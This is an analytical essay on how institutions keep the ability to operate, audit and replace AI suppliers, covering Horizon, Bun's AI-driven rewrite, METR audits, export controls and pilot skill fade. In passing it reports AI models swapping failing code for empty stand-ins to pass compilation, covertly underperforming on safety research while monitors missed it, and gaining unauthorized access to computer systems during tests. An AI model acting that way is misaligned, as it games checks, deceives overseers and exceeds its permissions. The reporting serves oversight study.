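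His second objection is that the policies can do harm. A requirement for human oversight gives an agency a reason to adopt an algorithm it might otherwise have rejected, and lets both the agency and the supplier blame the overseer when something goes wrong. Green would instead require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that their form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan.

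Human oversight has purposes besides catching errors. A claimant may want to explain an unusual situation to a person, and an official who can make exceptions is useful even if they rarely find a mistake. But these benefits also depend on the official having time and authority. Overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule, as Green pointed out in comments reported by the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Even so, Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American plans for government AI, including the White House's policy framework and several state bills.

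### The Post Office and Horizon

The best-documented failure to audit a supplier's system happened at the British Post Office and involved ordinary accounting software. In 1999 the state-owned company began installing the Horizon system in its branches. ICL, a British subsidiary of Fujitsu that later took Fujitsu's name, built and ran it. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office held them liable for missing money.

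At the end of each accounting period, Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have, and the subpostmaster counted what was there. If the count was lower, the branch had a shortfall. Visiting Post Office auditors made the same comparison. This could reveal a discrepancy, but not whether the count or Horizon's figure was wrong. Subpostmasters had once been able to search their own paper accounts for a mistake, but Horizon gave them only limited reports.

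Horizon was sometimes wrong. One bug, which came to light in 2010, affected 62 branches. Fujitsu's support engineers kept a log of known errors, and some of the engineers could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. For years the Post Office publicly denied that anyone could do this.

Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people were prosecuted over shortfalls, about 700 of them by the Post Office itself. Some went to prison, and many others used their savings to repay money they had never taken. English courts presume that a computer is working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The defendants had little chance of finding such evidence, because Fujitsu held most of it. In 2013, a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that a Fujitsu engineer had given expert evidence for the prosecution without disclosing bugs he knew about.

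The Post Office employed accountants and investigators but had few people who could examine the software. It still had plenty of warnings. Subpostmasters complained from the beginning, and some Post Office staff discussed the 62-branch bug with Fujitsu in 2010. That August, Rod Ismay, a senior manager, defended Horizon in an internal report. He also warned that criminal prosecutions would have to stop if the Post Office appeared to doubt its own system, which gave the company a strong reason not to investigate.

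When the Post Office did allow an outside review, the reviewers found problems fairly quickly. Second Sight, a forensic accounting firm that started work in 2012, reported a year later that two bugs had affected 76 branches. The Post Office emphasized in public that the firm had not found a system-wide fault. It ended the firm's work in 2015.

A group of 555 claimants led by Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, then sued the company. Their lawyers obtained Fujitsu's error log and support records, and computer experts for both sides examined them. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court judge compared the company's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". The court found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts.

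In April 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that overturned hundreds more. Compensation has passed £1 billion. A public inquiry led by Wyn Williams reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. Williams also concluded that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original system could make errors.

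The court case showed that a proper audit had been possible all along. It required experts who could understand the records, access to those records, and a client who wanted the answer. The Post Office could have hired the experts and pressed Fujitsu for the records much earlier, so its lack of technical skill explains only part of the failure.

Fujitsu's engineers could usually explain a bug once they found it, but an AI supplier may be unable to explain its system's decisions. Brookings points out that these may be unclear even to the system's developers.

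### Who understands half a million lines of code?

Software companies now face this problem too, because AI agents can write a program much faster than anyone can read it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an extreme case. Bun, which Sumner created, is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. He wanted to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept making Bun crash. Copies of Anthropic's Claude, up to about 64 at a time, did the translation in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

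Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so both benefit from the story, but it has some independent confirmation. Willison (2026) looked inside his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, a sign that the company was shipping the new version.

Nobody could have read all the new code before it went in. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,500 hours to read the million or so added lines. Sumner says he read a lot of it alongside the original, but he relied mainly on two other checks. First, at least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the new code but none of the reasoning behind it, and they had instructions to assume it was wrong. Second, the new version had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million separate checks. The tests are written in a third language, so they worked on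 both versions. Sumner confirmed by hand that they were running.

That precaution was sensible, because when he told Claude to get the code to compile, it replaced some of the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions, and the substitutions stopped within a few hours.

The translation introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed, while the new version fixed 128 old ones. The new bugs show what tests can miss. A temporary number the AI had left in one file reduced the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects needed more than that, but evidently no test did. Another bug appeared only in the finished product, because Rust leaves out certain lines there that it includes in the version programmers use for debugging.

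GitHub moved more slowly when it rewrote the software behind its Copilot coding agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14 and a half weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 worth of AI use, as Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, but the project also involved human review and automated tests. GitHub added the code in 128 batches while it kept releasing new versions. The batches averaged more than 6,000 lines, which is a lot to review at once, but GitHub's schedule, unlike Bun's 11 days, would have given three or four full-time reviewers enough time to read all the code.

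Bun's programmers probably still understand their program. Sumner had Claude keep the old structure, so that anyone who knew the Zig version could follow the Rust one. They had learned the program by working on it for years, and Sumner wrote the first version himself over a year, before language models could help. Danjou, who released a Rust program without being able to write Rust, argues that translating a program is safer than starting again. A translation repeats decisions that people have already made, and the tests preserve what people learned about odd cases.

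There is a fairly strong case that tests can replace understanding altogether. Even before AI, no one person understood every line of a large program, and many of the people who had written it were gone. A test can still be used after the person who wrote it leaves, and a beginner can run it as well as an expert. If a program behaves correctly in every case that matters, its users may not care whether anyone can explain how it works.

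But someone had to know which cases mattered and what the right answers were. Bun's programmers had built up that knowledge before the translation began. A new feature needs new tests, and if the same AI writes the feature and its tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both, so that a faulty program passes.

A benefits office could borrow the idea by keeping a few hundred old claims with agreed answers and running each new version of its AI on them. This would reveal a sudden drop in quality even with no expert present. It would work less well for the claim with the missing clinic records, because old files usually contain whatever the examiner eventually found. To test whether the AI detects missing records, someone would have to rebuild the file as it looked on the first day. Examiners would also have to update the answers whenever the law changed.

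### Hiring outside auditors

An organization that lacks experts can hire some, as companies do when they pay accountants to audit their books. Financial auditors work to detailed standards, and the law requires them to be independent of the client. AI auditors have far fewer standards and legal rules to follow, even when they examine companies that know a great deal about AI.

METR, the group that measures AI time horizons, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) considers whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. The reviewers agreed with the company that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They called Anthropic's report "far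 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared to outsiders.

The October review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked or censored the review but removed nothing. METR had much more access for its next project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions, but readers still can't check its reasoning.

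In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that hosts some of them.

METR's record suggests it is willing to disagree in public. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the danger from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Gyges is still right about authority, because METR can say that an argument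 is weak but can't make Anthropic act on that judgment.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks the science of auditing is less developed than discussions of it suggest. AI companies don't make standard claims about safety that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Even an auditor with complete access and independence would have to rely heavily on judgment.

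The US government is pressing ahead with outside audits anyway. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

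Such an audit would be of limited use to a benefits office. It might show that a supplier tests its models carefully and protects them from theft, but not that the drafts for disability claims are right. The office would need people who understand both the claims and the technology. In an April 2026 report, Brookings found that federal agencies had advertised only 160 full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025.

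### AI that audits AI

AI often produces more output than people can check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize computer code. The model caught more planted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that weren't there. People working with the model made fewer false reports than the model did alone.

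*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports what Anthropic found when it used Claude to search records of its own models' behaviour for serious incidents. In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. It had found them with an AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of relevant transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic came across these in August while gathering material for METR, an outside auditor, so the audit helped before METR had read anything.

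Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search found the same four serious cases and no others. Reviewing the flagged transcripts by hand, at five minutes each, would take almost 400 years of full-time work. People could not realistically have done that, but they could still check a sample of what Claude had dismissed.

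A second AI adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two reviewers who each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but still one in ten if they always miss the same ones. Real models fall somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. A model from a different company may help, but the paper also found that larger and more accurate models tended to make similar errors even when different companies built them.

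An AI reviewer also has to be trying to do the job. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it.

An organization can test an AI reviewer by planting errors in the work and counting how many it catches. This directly estimates *q*, the catch rate that determines how far a clean sample can be trusted. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones. Changing a date is easy, but it takes someone who has decided a lot of claims to remove the one medical record that would have changed the decision and leave a file that still looks complete.

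## Can an institution change its AI supplier or go on without one?

An institution that finds that its AI makes too many mistakes can buy a model from another supplier, run a model itself, or give the work back to people. These options require different kinds of capacity.

| Replacement | What the institution needs |
|---|---|
| Another supplier's model | Its own data, a contract it can leave, engineers to connect the new model, and a way to tell whether the new drafts are as good |
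| A model it runs itself | All of that, plus hardware or a hosting company, and technical staff to install, secure and update the model |
| People | Enough staff who can do the job unaided, written procedures that still match the law, and time to absorb the extra work |

Being able to change AI suppliers doesn't keep an institution able to work without one. Suppose the invented benefits office changes supplier every two years and always gets a good price. Its examiners still only review drafts, whichever company's model wrote them, so fewer and fewer of them can decide a hard claim alone. Easy switching may even speed up this loss, because a manager who can always call a rival supplier has less reason to pay for people as a fallback.

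### How lock-in builds up

A customer is locked in when leaving a supplier would cost so much that the customer stays even on bad terms. Farrell and Klemperer's survey *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007) describes how companies often attract new customers with low prices, then charge more once leaving has become expensive. In the benefits office, the cost of leaving would build up in stages.

An office's ability to change suppliers depends first on its data. Each time an examiner corrects a draft, the correction records what the model got wrong and what the answer should have been. After a year the office has thousands of these corrections, which are its best material for testing a rival model. If they are stored in the supplier's system and the contract doesn't give the office a right to them, the office may have to start collecting them again.

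Engineers connect the AI to the records system, the payment system and the staff login. Each connection needs a security review, and would need another if the institution changed suppliers.

The office also adapts its instructions to one model. Suppose the model keeps denying claims because of short gaps in treatment, so somebody adds a line telling it to disregard gaps. A new model that never made this mistake might apply the line too literally and disregard a ten-year gap. Tests that staff wrote to catch the old model's errors may also miss the new one's. These problems can also arise when a supplier replaces its own model with a newer version.

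Examiners learn which parts of a model's drafts need a second look, but much of this skill is specific to that model's weaknesses. After a switch to another model, they may check the wrong things for a while.

The knowledge of how the office worked before AI is probably the last to be lost, as people retire. The office needs that knowledge to return to manual work, and also to change supplier well. Someone has to write the requirements, choose the test claims and decide which draft is right when two models disagree. Without people who can do this, the office can still switch, but it will choose mostly on price and what the salespeople tell it.

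Simple arithmetic shows how much bad treatment a locked-in customer will put up with. Ignoring interest, staying is cheaper as long as

extra yearly price < cost of switching ÷ years of remaining use

If switching costs $2 million and the office expects to use the system for five more years, the supplier can charge up to $400,000 a year more than a rival. The supplier can also let quality decline, and the office may tolerate more of that than it should, because a wrong denial mostly harms the claimant.

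AI also makes parts of switching suppliers easier. Language models take instructions in ordinary English, so moving a prompt is much less work than moving an old payroll program. Agents that could translate all of Bun's code can presumably rebuild the connections to a records system. The technical work of switching may therefore shrink over the next few years. But Bun's translation depended on a large set of tests, and an office that has lost its experts would struggle to write equivalent tests for disability claims.

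### Eighteen days without the newest models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Fable 5 had gone on sale three days earlier, and selected organizations were using Mythos 5, mainly for cybersecurity. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own security.

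Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. It thought the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic suspends Fable 5 & Mythos 5 after US order*, reports that the company had reviewed a demonstration and found it exposed only a few known, fairly simple software flaws.

Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so customers could fall back on an older one with the same contract and connections. Most had probably been using one of those models the week before. There is little record of what customers did. B2B News' *The kill switch is real* describes banks, law firms and software companies discovering that they did not control their own critical tools, but it doesn't name any. iStart's *A/NZ’s Anthropic sovereignty wake-up call* points out that Fable was only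 three days old, so hardly anyone could have rebuilt their work around it.

Security teams lost more, because the older models were less useful to them. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Bloomberg Government that many companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*). The order cut those experiments short. But the security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco kept an earlier version, Mythos Preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*).

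Parts of the US government also lost access under the order. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites two people who said that some analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) learned a week after the order that they would lose Mythos 5. One of the two sources thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements. A US official reportedly said that the NSA's red teams, which test its own networks by attacking them, had lost Mythos altogether. A government may therefore not notice that one of its agencies depends on a supplier until an order takes effect.

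New Zealand's case is less clear than the headlines suggested. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had just received access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for early users. B2B News, citing the broadcaster RNZ, implied that the centre kept this access after the order. *Five Eyes warns businesses their AI agents are open doors for attackers* (2026), which B2B News published eleven days after the order, still described the centre as having access. The centre may have lost nothing, but neither article directly confirms this, and the European agency's experience shows that being an ally did not guarantee access.

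In *Mythos/Fable Revocation Response* (2026), Marcus, a member of the public, asked the centre's parent agency for any papers on losing the models and how to replace them. He also asked whether anyone had identified the risk before June 12. The agency said it needed more time for consultations and postponed its decision until August 21. Those papers would be better evidence of whether New Zealand had a fallback than any news report.

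In *Cyber readiness in the frontier AI era*, the NCSC publicly told government bodies that they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected, and that ordinary security measures were still the most effective defence. This is sensible advice for a ministry that is behind on basics such as software updates, but it is less reassuring for the NCSC itself, which wanted Mythos in order to understand what attackers might soon be able to do.

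The government began to relax the order after two weeks by letting Anthropic supply some trusted American organizations, according to the Reuters story *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), which ran in the South China Morning Post. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on July 1 (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

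The risk did not end with the order. *Global AI shut down* (2026), by the New Zealand law firm Hudson Gavin Martin, describes export controls as a de facto licensing system for advanced models. It notes that OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models generally available only after sharing them with the US government. A New Zealand bank that moved from Anthropic to OpenAI would still depend on decisions made in Washington.

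### The Pentagon tries to remove Claude

The Pentagon chose to leave Anthropic and gave itself months to do it, so its experience is a better test of lock-in. The dispute began over Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude. The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to allow any lawful use. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree, and it refused the day before.

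On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That put the deadline at the beginning of September.

The department acted as though it had not found a substitute. In April, Axios reported that the NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview, and that other parts of the department were using it more widely. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to its account in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026). At the same time, the White House was discussing wider federal use of the model, according to Axios' *Trump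 officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Even officials who disliked the company conceded that its tools could help national security.

One explanation is that the department could not easily find Claude, let alone remove it. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, point out that federal agencies also get Claude inside other companies' products. Palantir built it into platforms that the military has used in operations involving Iran, Microsoft put it in Copilot, and Amazon offers it through its Bedrock cloud service. Programmers have also written a lot of software with Claude Code, and nobody can reliably tell it from code that people wrote.

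Some of these forms of dependence are more serious than others. Software that Claude wrote keeps running after an office stops using Claude, so it would complicate a strict ban but wouldn't stop the office from operating. Bedrock also sells other companies' models, so an agency may be able to switch models there without changing much else. Claude is probably hardest to replace on Palantir's military platforms, because someone would have to test the new model on work where mistakes can kill people.

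Goodwin and Salem read the six-month phase-out as a sign that the government was applying pressure and did not really see an urgent threat. They note that the administration later softened its position and permitted some continued use. But a department that did see a threat might also have needed six months, so the length of the phase-out isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The NSA's interest in Mythos suggests another reason for the delay, that Anthropic had the model the agency wanted. A customer in that position has few good alternatives, and would have the same difficulty even if it had kept all its skilled staff.

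The legal dispute is still open. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, Reuters reported in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with a California federal court's decision on a parallel designation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Bot Mutiny had seen no ruling on the request by October 14. It is not publicly known how much of the department's work still ran on Claude when the deadline passed.

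The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anyone who rents a model faces a similar risk, because the supplier can change, restrict or withdraw it. In June, the government showed that it could force a supplier to do so.

### Running a model in house

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that make up the model. Anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. Hudson Gavin Martin point out that nobody can recall the weights once they are public, so an institution with its own copy would keep working through an order like the one in June.

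The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones that the public can use, so quality is no longer the main objection to using them. A benefits office that was happy with its AI drafts a year ago would probably find an open-weight model good enough now, but a cyber agency might not, because attackers may have newer models.

The hardware is expensive but not out of reach for a large agency. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, a chip widely used for AI, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs eight of them:

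8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes

That leaves a little over a tenth of the memory for the claims the model is processing. A server with eight such chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a busy office would need several, plus a spare.

Staff are likely to be the harder part. Someone has to install the model, protect it, watch for failures and replace it when a better one appears. The British government already struggles to fill its digital jobs, and it would have to find these people in the same job market. They also need regular practice, because a model that has sat unused for three years, with nobody ever having run real claims through it, is a poor fallback.

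A hosting company can supply the hardware and the staff. The office then depends on a supplier again, but one with much less power over it, because several companies can run the same weights. If one raises its price, the office can move to another and keep the same model, so its instructions, tests and examiners' habits still apply. With a closed model, the office can switch hosts this way only if the developer lets more than one cloud company sell the model, and even then the developer can withdraw it from all of them.

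Open weights also carry political risks. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which would rule them out for the Pentagon and make many other governments hesitate. Hudson Gavin Martin cite reports that China is considering rules on the distribution of such models. Institutions could still use copies they had already downloaded, but any that could not get new versions would fall further behind every month.

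Goodwin and Salem want the US government to go further and have civil servants design and develop the AI tools it needs, starting with national security. They worry mainly about democratic accountability, because a contract negotiated between a cabinet secretary and a company can settle questions they think Congress should decide. Their case is strongest for uses such as surveillance, where the supplier's own scruples are one of the few limits on what the government does. Building a competitive model from scratch would be far beyond most agencies, but adapting an open-weight model would give them much of the same control for far less money.

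Running its own model would not make the benefits office any better at deciding claims, because its examiners would still be reviewing drafts written by a machine.

### Firms that went back to people

The best-known return from AI to human work, at the Swedish payments company Klarna, is more limited than it sounds. In February 2024, Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. He wanted customers to always be able to reach a person. Klarna began a trial in which people would work remotely with flexible hours, and he hoped to recruit students and people in rural areas.

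Klarna kept the AI assistant, and later in 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Klarna was adding people for the conversations that AI handled badly. It could find them because it had never stopped using human agents, many of whom worked for outside firms, and because a new agent can learn to answer questions about a late payment fairly quickly.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed job cuts linked to AI before the affected staff could lose their skills. In July 2025 it announced it was cutting 45 customer-service jobs and said a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologized, admitted the jobs were not redundant, and let the staff keep them. The bank had overestimated how much work the bot would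 save, and the union caught the mistake while the staff were still there.

McDonald's could return to human order-taking even more easily. In 2024 it ended a trial in which IBM software took drive-through orders at more than 100 American restaurants. Employees had kept taking orders at thousands of its other restaurants, so the company still had plenty of people who knew how to do it.

All three companies still had the people and the knowledge, so these cases don't show that an organization can recover skills it has lost. They are also the cases that became public. A company that quietly rehired its staff, or wanted to but couldn't find them, would not make the news.

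A cyberattack in New Zealand came closer to testing whether people can take over without warning, though it did not involve AI. In November 2026, it disabled the systems that the publisher Allied Media uses to produce its newspapers. The Otago Daily Times came out only because staff laid out every page by hand, and it had 20 pages instead of the usual 36, as Oliver (2026) reports in *Hacked! Two media organisations have been targeted by cyber attacks*. Two of the publisher's smaller papers did not appear for two days. Someone at the Otago Daily Times evidently still knew how to lay out a page without the software, or could work it out quickly. The smaller papers may have lacked such people, or just the time and equipment.

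### Three weeks and ten years

Most offices can survive a short outage without any skill at all, because they can wait. Suppose the invented benefits office receives 800 claims a week and can decide all of them with AI. If the AI stops, the backlog grows to

(claims arriving − claims staff can decide alone) × weeks

In the second year after the office bought its system, staff can still decide 400 a week by themselves, but by the tenth year they can decide 100.

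| Outage | Backlog in year 2 | Backlog in year 10 | Backlog if staff decide nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1,200 | 2,100 | 2,400 |
| 1 year | 20,800 | 36,400 | 41,600 |

If the office can clear an extra 80 claims a week with overtime once the AI returns, it would clear the backlog from the three-week outage in 15 weeks if the outage happened in the second year and 26 weeks if it happened in the tenth. Even if staff had processed no claims during the outage, the office would recover within 30 weeks. Clearing the backlog from a full year without AI would take five years if that happened in the second year and almost nine if it happened in the tenth. Recovering from a short outage therefore doesn't show that the office could cope without AI.

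A year without any AI is unlikely while several suppliers and open-weight models exist. Only something that affected many models at once would cause it, such as a court order, a shared security flaw, or export controls on every American company. But even a partial loss of AI could last much longer than the one in June, as the Afghan air force's loss of its contractors did.

The 2026 cases also happened while almost everyone involved remembered working without AI. An examiner who is 35 today probably learned the job before language models could help. In 2036, an office that adopted AI this year may have ten years of hires who never learned the job without it, and the retired examiners it would have called back in 2027 will be in their seventies. Klarna could advertise for people in 2025 because call centres worldwide were still training them.

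## Which practices keep an organization able to operate, audit and replace its AI?

An office that wants staff who can decide hard claims on their own in 2036 has to start training them while it still has people who can teach. Airlines and navies have dealt with a similar problem for decades, and banks and governments have recently written rules about dependence on suppliers. Most of these practices predate today's AI, so the evidence for them is largely indirect.

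### Flying by hand

Airline pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing, but they may have to take over from the autopilot at any moment. US rules therefore require them to practise certain manoeuvres by hand in training, such as recovering from a stall or taking off with a failed engine. The Federal Aviation Administration's voluntary guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), also encourages airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time on ordinary flights, when the captain judges that the weather and traffic allow it. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. Even aviation seems to have no agreed figure for how much practice is enough.

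European regulators are more cautious about letting pilots practise manual flying with passengers aboard. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, recommends that airlines carefully assess when pilots may do so. European airlines' policies range from using full automation except at take-off and landing to switching it off whenever possible.

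Some flying skills fade much faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flight hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator. Only two ever practised with all the automatic aids off, but most could still read the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. They did much worse at the mental work that the flight computer normally replaces. When they had to navigate without it, only one completed the arrival, the approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. Nearly all could still operate the old navigation equipment, but many lost track of where they were or what came next.

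The researchers also planted faults and secretly disabled the warnings that would have identified them. When a pilot's altimeter began to give false readings, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 12 still strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. The five who never compared the reading with the cockpit's other altimeters all strayed. False airspeed readings led 15 pilots to trigger the stall warning, half of them at least four times. The seven pilots who said they sometimes practised such faults at their airline did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures.

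Pilots also fly less precisely by hand if they get little recent practice. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less precise than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. Airlines had not assigned pilots to long-haul routes at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap. In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen found that 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres below the standard for an airline licence, though a single test can't show whether their skills had declined.

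Deciding a disability claim is more like navigating a plane than steering it. If the pilots are a guide, an examiner who has reviewed drafts for years may still write a good decision letter but fail to notice that a clinic's records are missing. Pilots' attention matters as well as their practice. Their minds wandered about 20 percent of the time when the flight computer was navigating and 5 percent when they did it themselves, and those whose minds wandered most made the most navigation errors. The link between mind-wandering and errors is only a correlation in a small group, but it fits the findings on automation bias.

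Suppose each examiner in the invented office decides twenty claims a week with AI and ten without it. If all forty examiners work one day a week without AI, each decides two claims that day instead of four. The office loses 80 of its 800 weekly decisions, or 10%, but all its examiners get practice that helps them work through an outage and audit the AI's drafts. Nobody has tested whether one day a week is enough.

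### Steering by the stars

The US Navy gave up a manual skill and later tried to recover it. For more than a century, students at the Naval Academy learned celestial navigation, working out a ship's position from the angles of stars above the horizon. The academy cut the full course in 1998, after satellites made navigation far more accurate, and dropped the remaining lessons by 2006. The admiral in charge of training later said that officers had to learn a complex electronic system and that "we don't have infinite training time available" (Michigan Public's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* (2016)).

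Worries about jamming and cyberattacks led the Navy to resume celestial navigation training for ships' navigators in 2011 and for Naval Academy students in 2015. Arneson (2015), in *Charting a New Course*, reports that the head of the Navy ordered the change at the academy and that the subject is now in the manual of core skills for officers, so a later curriculum review can't easily drop it.

But the course includes only three hours of celestial navigation, and students won't finish it skilled with a sextant, according to AP's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*. In three hours, an officer can learn that the method exists and roughly how it works. Using it at sea takes practice, and nearly 600 students a year get a little on summer training cruises.

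The Navy was able to resume teaching celestial navigation partly because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped, and one of the academy's instructors shared his materials. A private foundation of experienced navigators, set up in the 1980s to preserve the skill, had disbanded in 2002 as its members died. If every school had also dropped the subject in the 1990s, the Navy would have had textbooks but few teachers.

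A fallback can be much worse than the main system and still be worth having. A skilled navigator with a sextant can find a ship's position to within about a mile and a half, which is accurate enough to cross an ocean, though not to navigate a harbour. Likewise, an office that handles 800 claims a week needs only enough people to process the urgent ones by hand.

### A core team that does real work

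An office could also concentrate its practice in a small group. Having eight examiners always work without AI would reduce output by 80 decisions a week, the same as having all forty do so one day a week. Under the simple model of forgetting, either choice would eventually leave the office with about a tenth of its capacity, but the small group would still be good at the job, whereas all forty examiners would be rusty if they shared the practice.

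Lewis (2026), in *AI in government*, gives another reason to keep experts in house. Most federal technology work is outsourced, and she warns that agencies tend to let suppliers define the problem the technology is supposed to solve. She wants agencies to hire civil servants with AI expertise and give them real influence, but she doesn't say how many to hire or what their duties should be.

For the number, an office can start from two needs. The team has to handle urgent claims during an outage, and in normal weeks it has to decide a sample of claims from scratch to check the AI's work. The same people can do both, so only the larger need counts:

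core team = larger of (urgent claims, audit claims) ÷ claims per expert + cover + teachers

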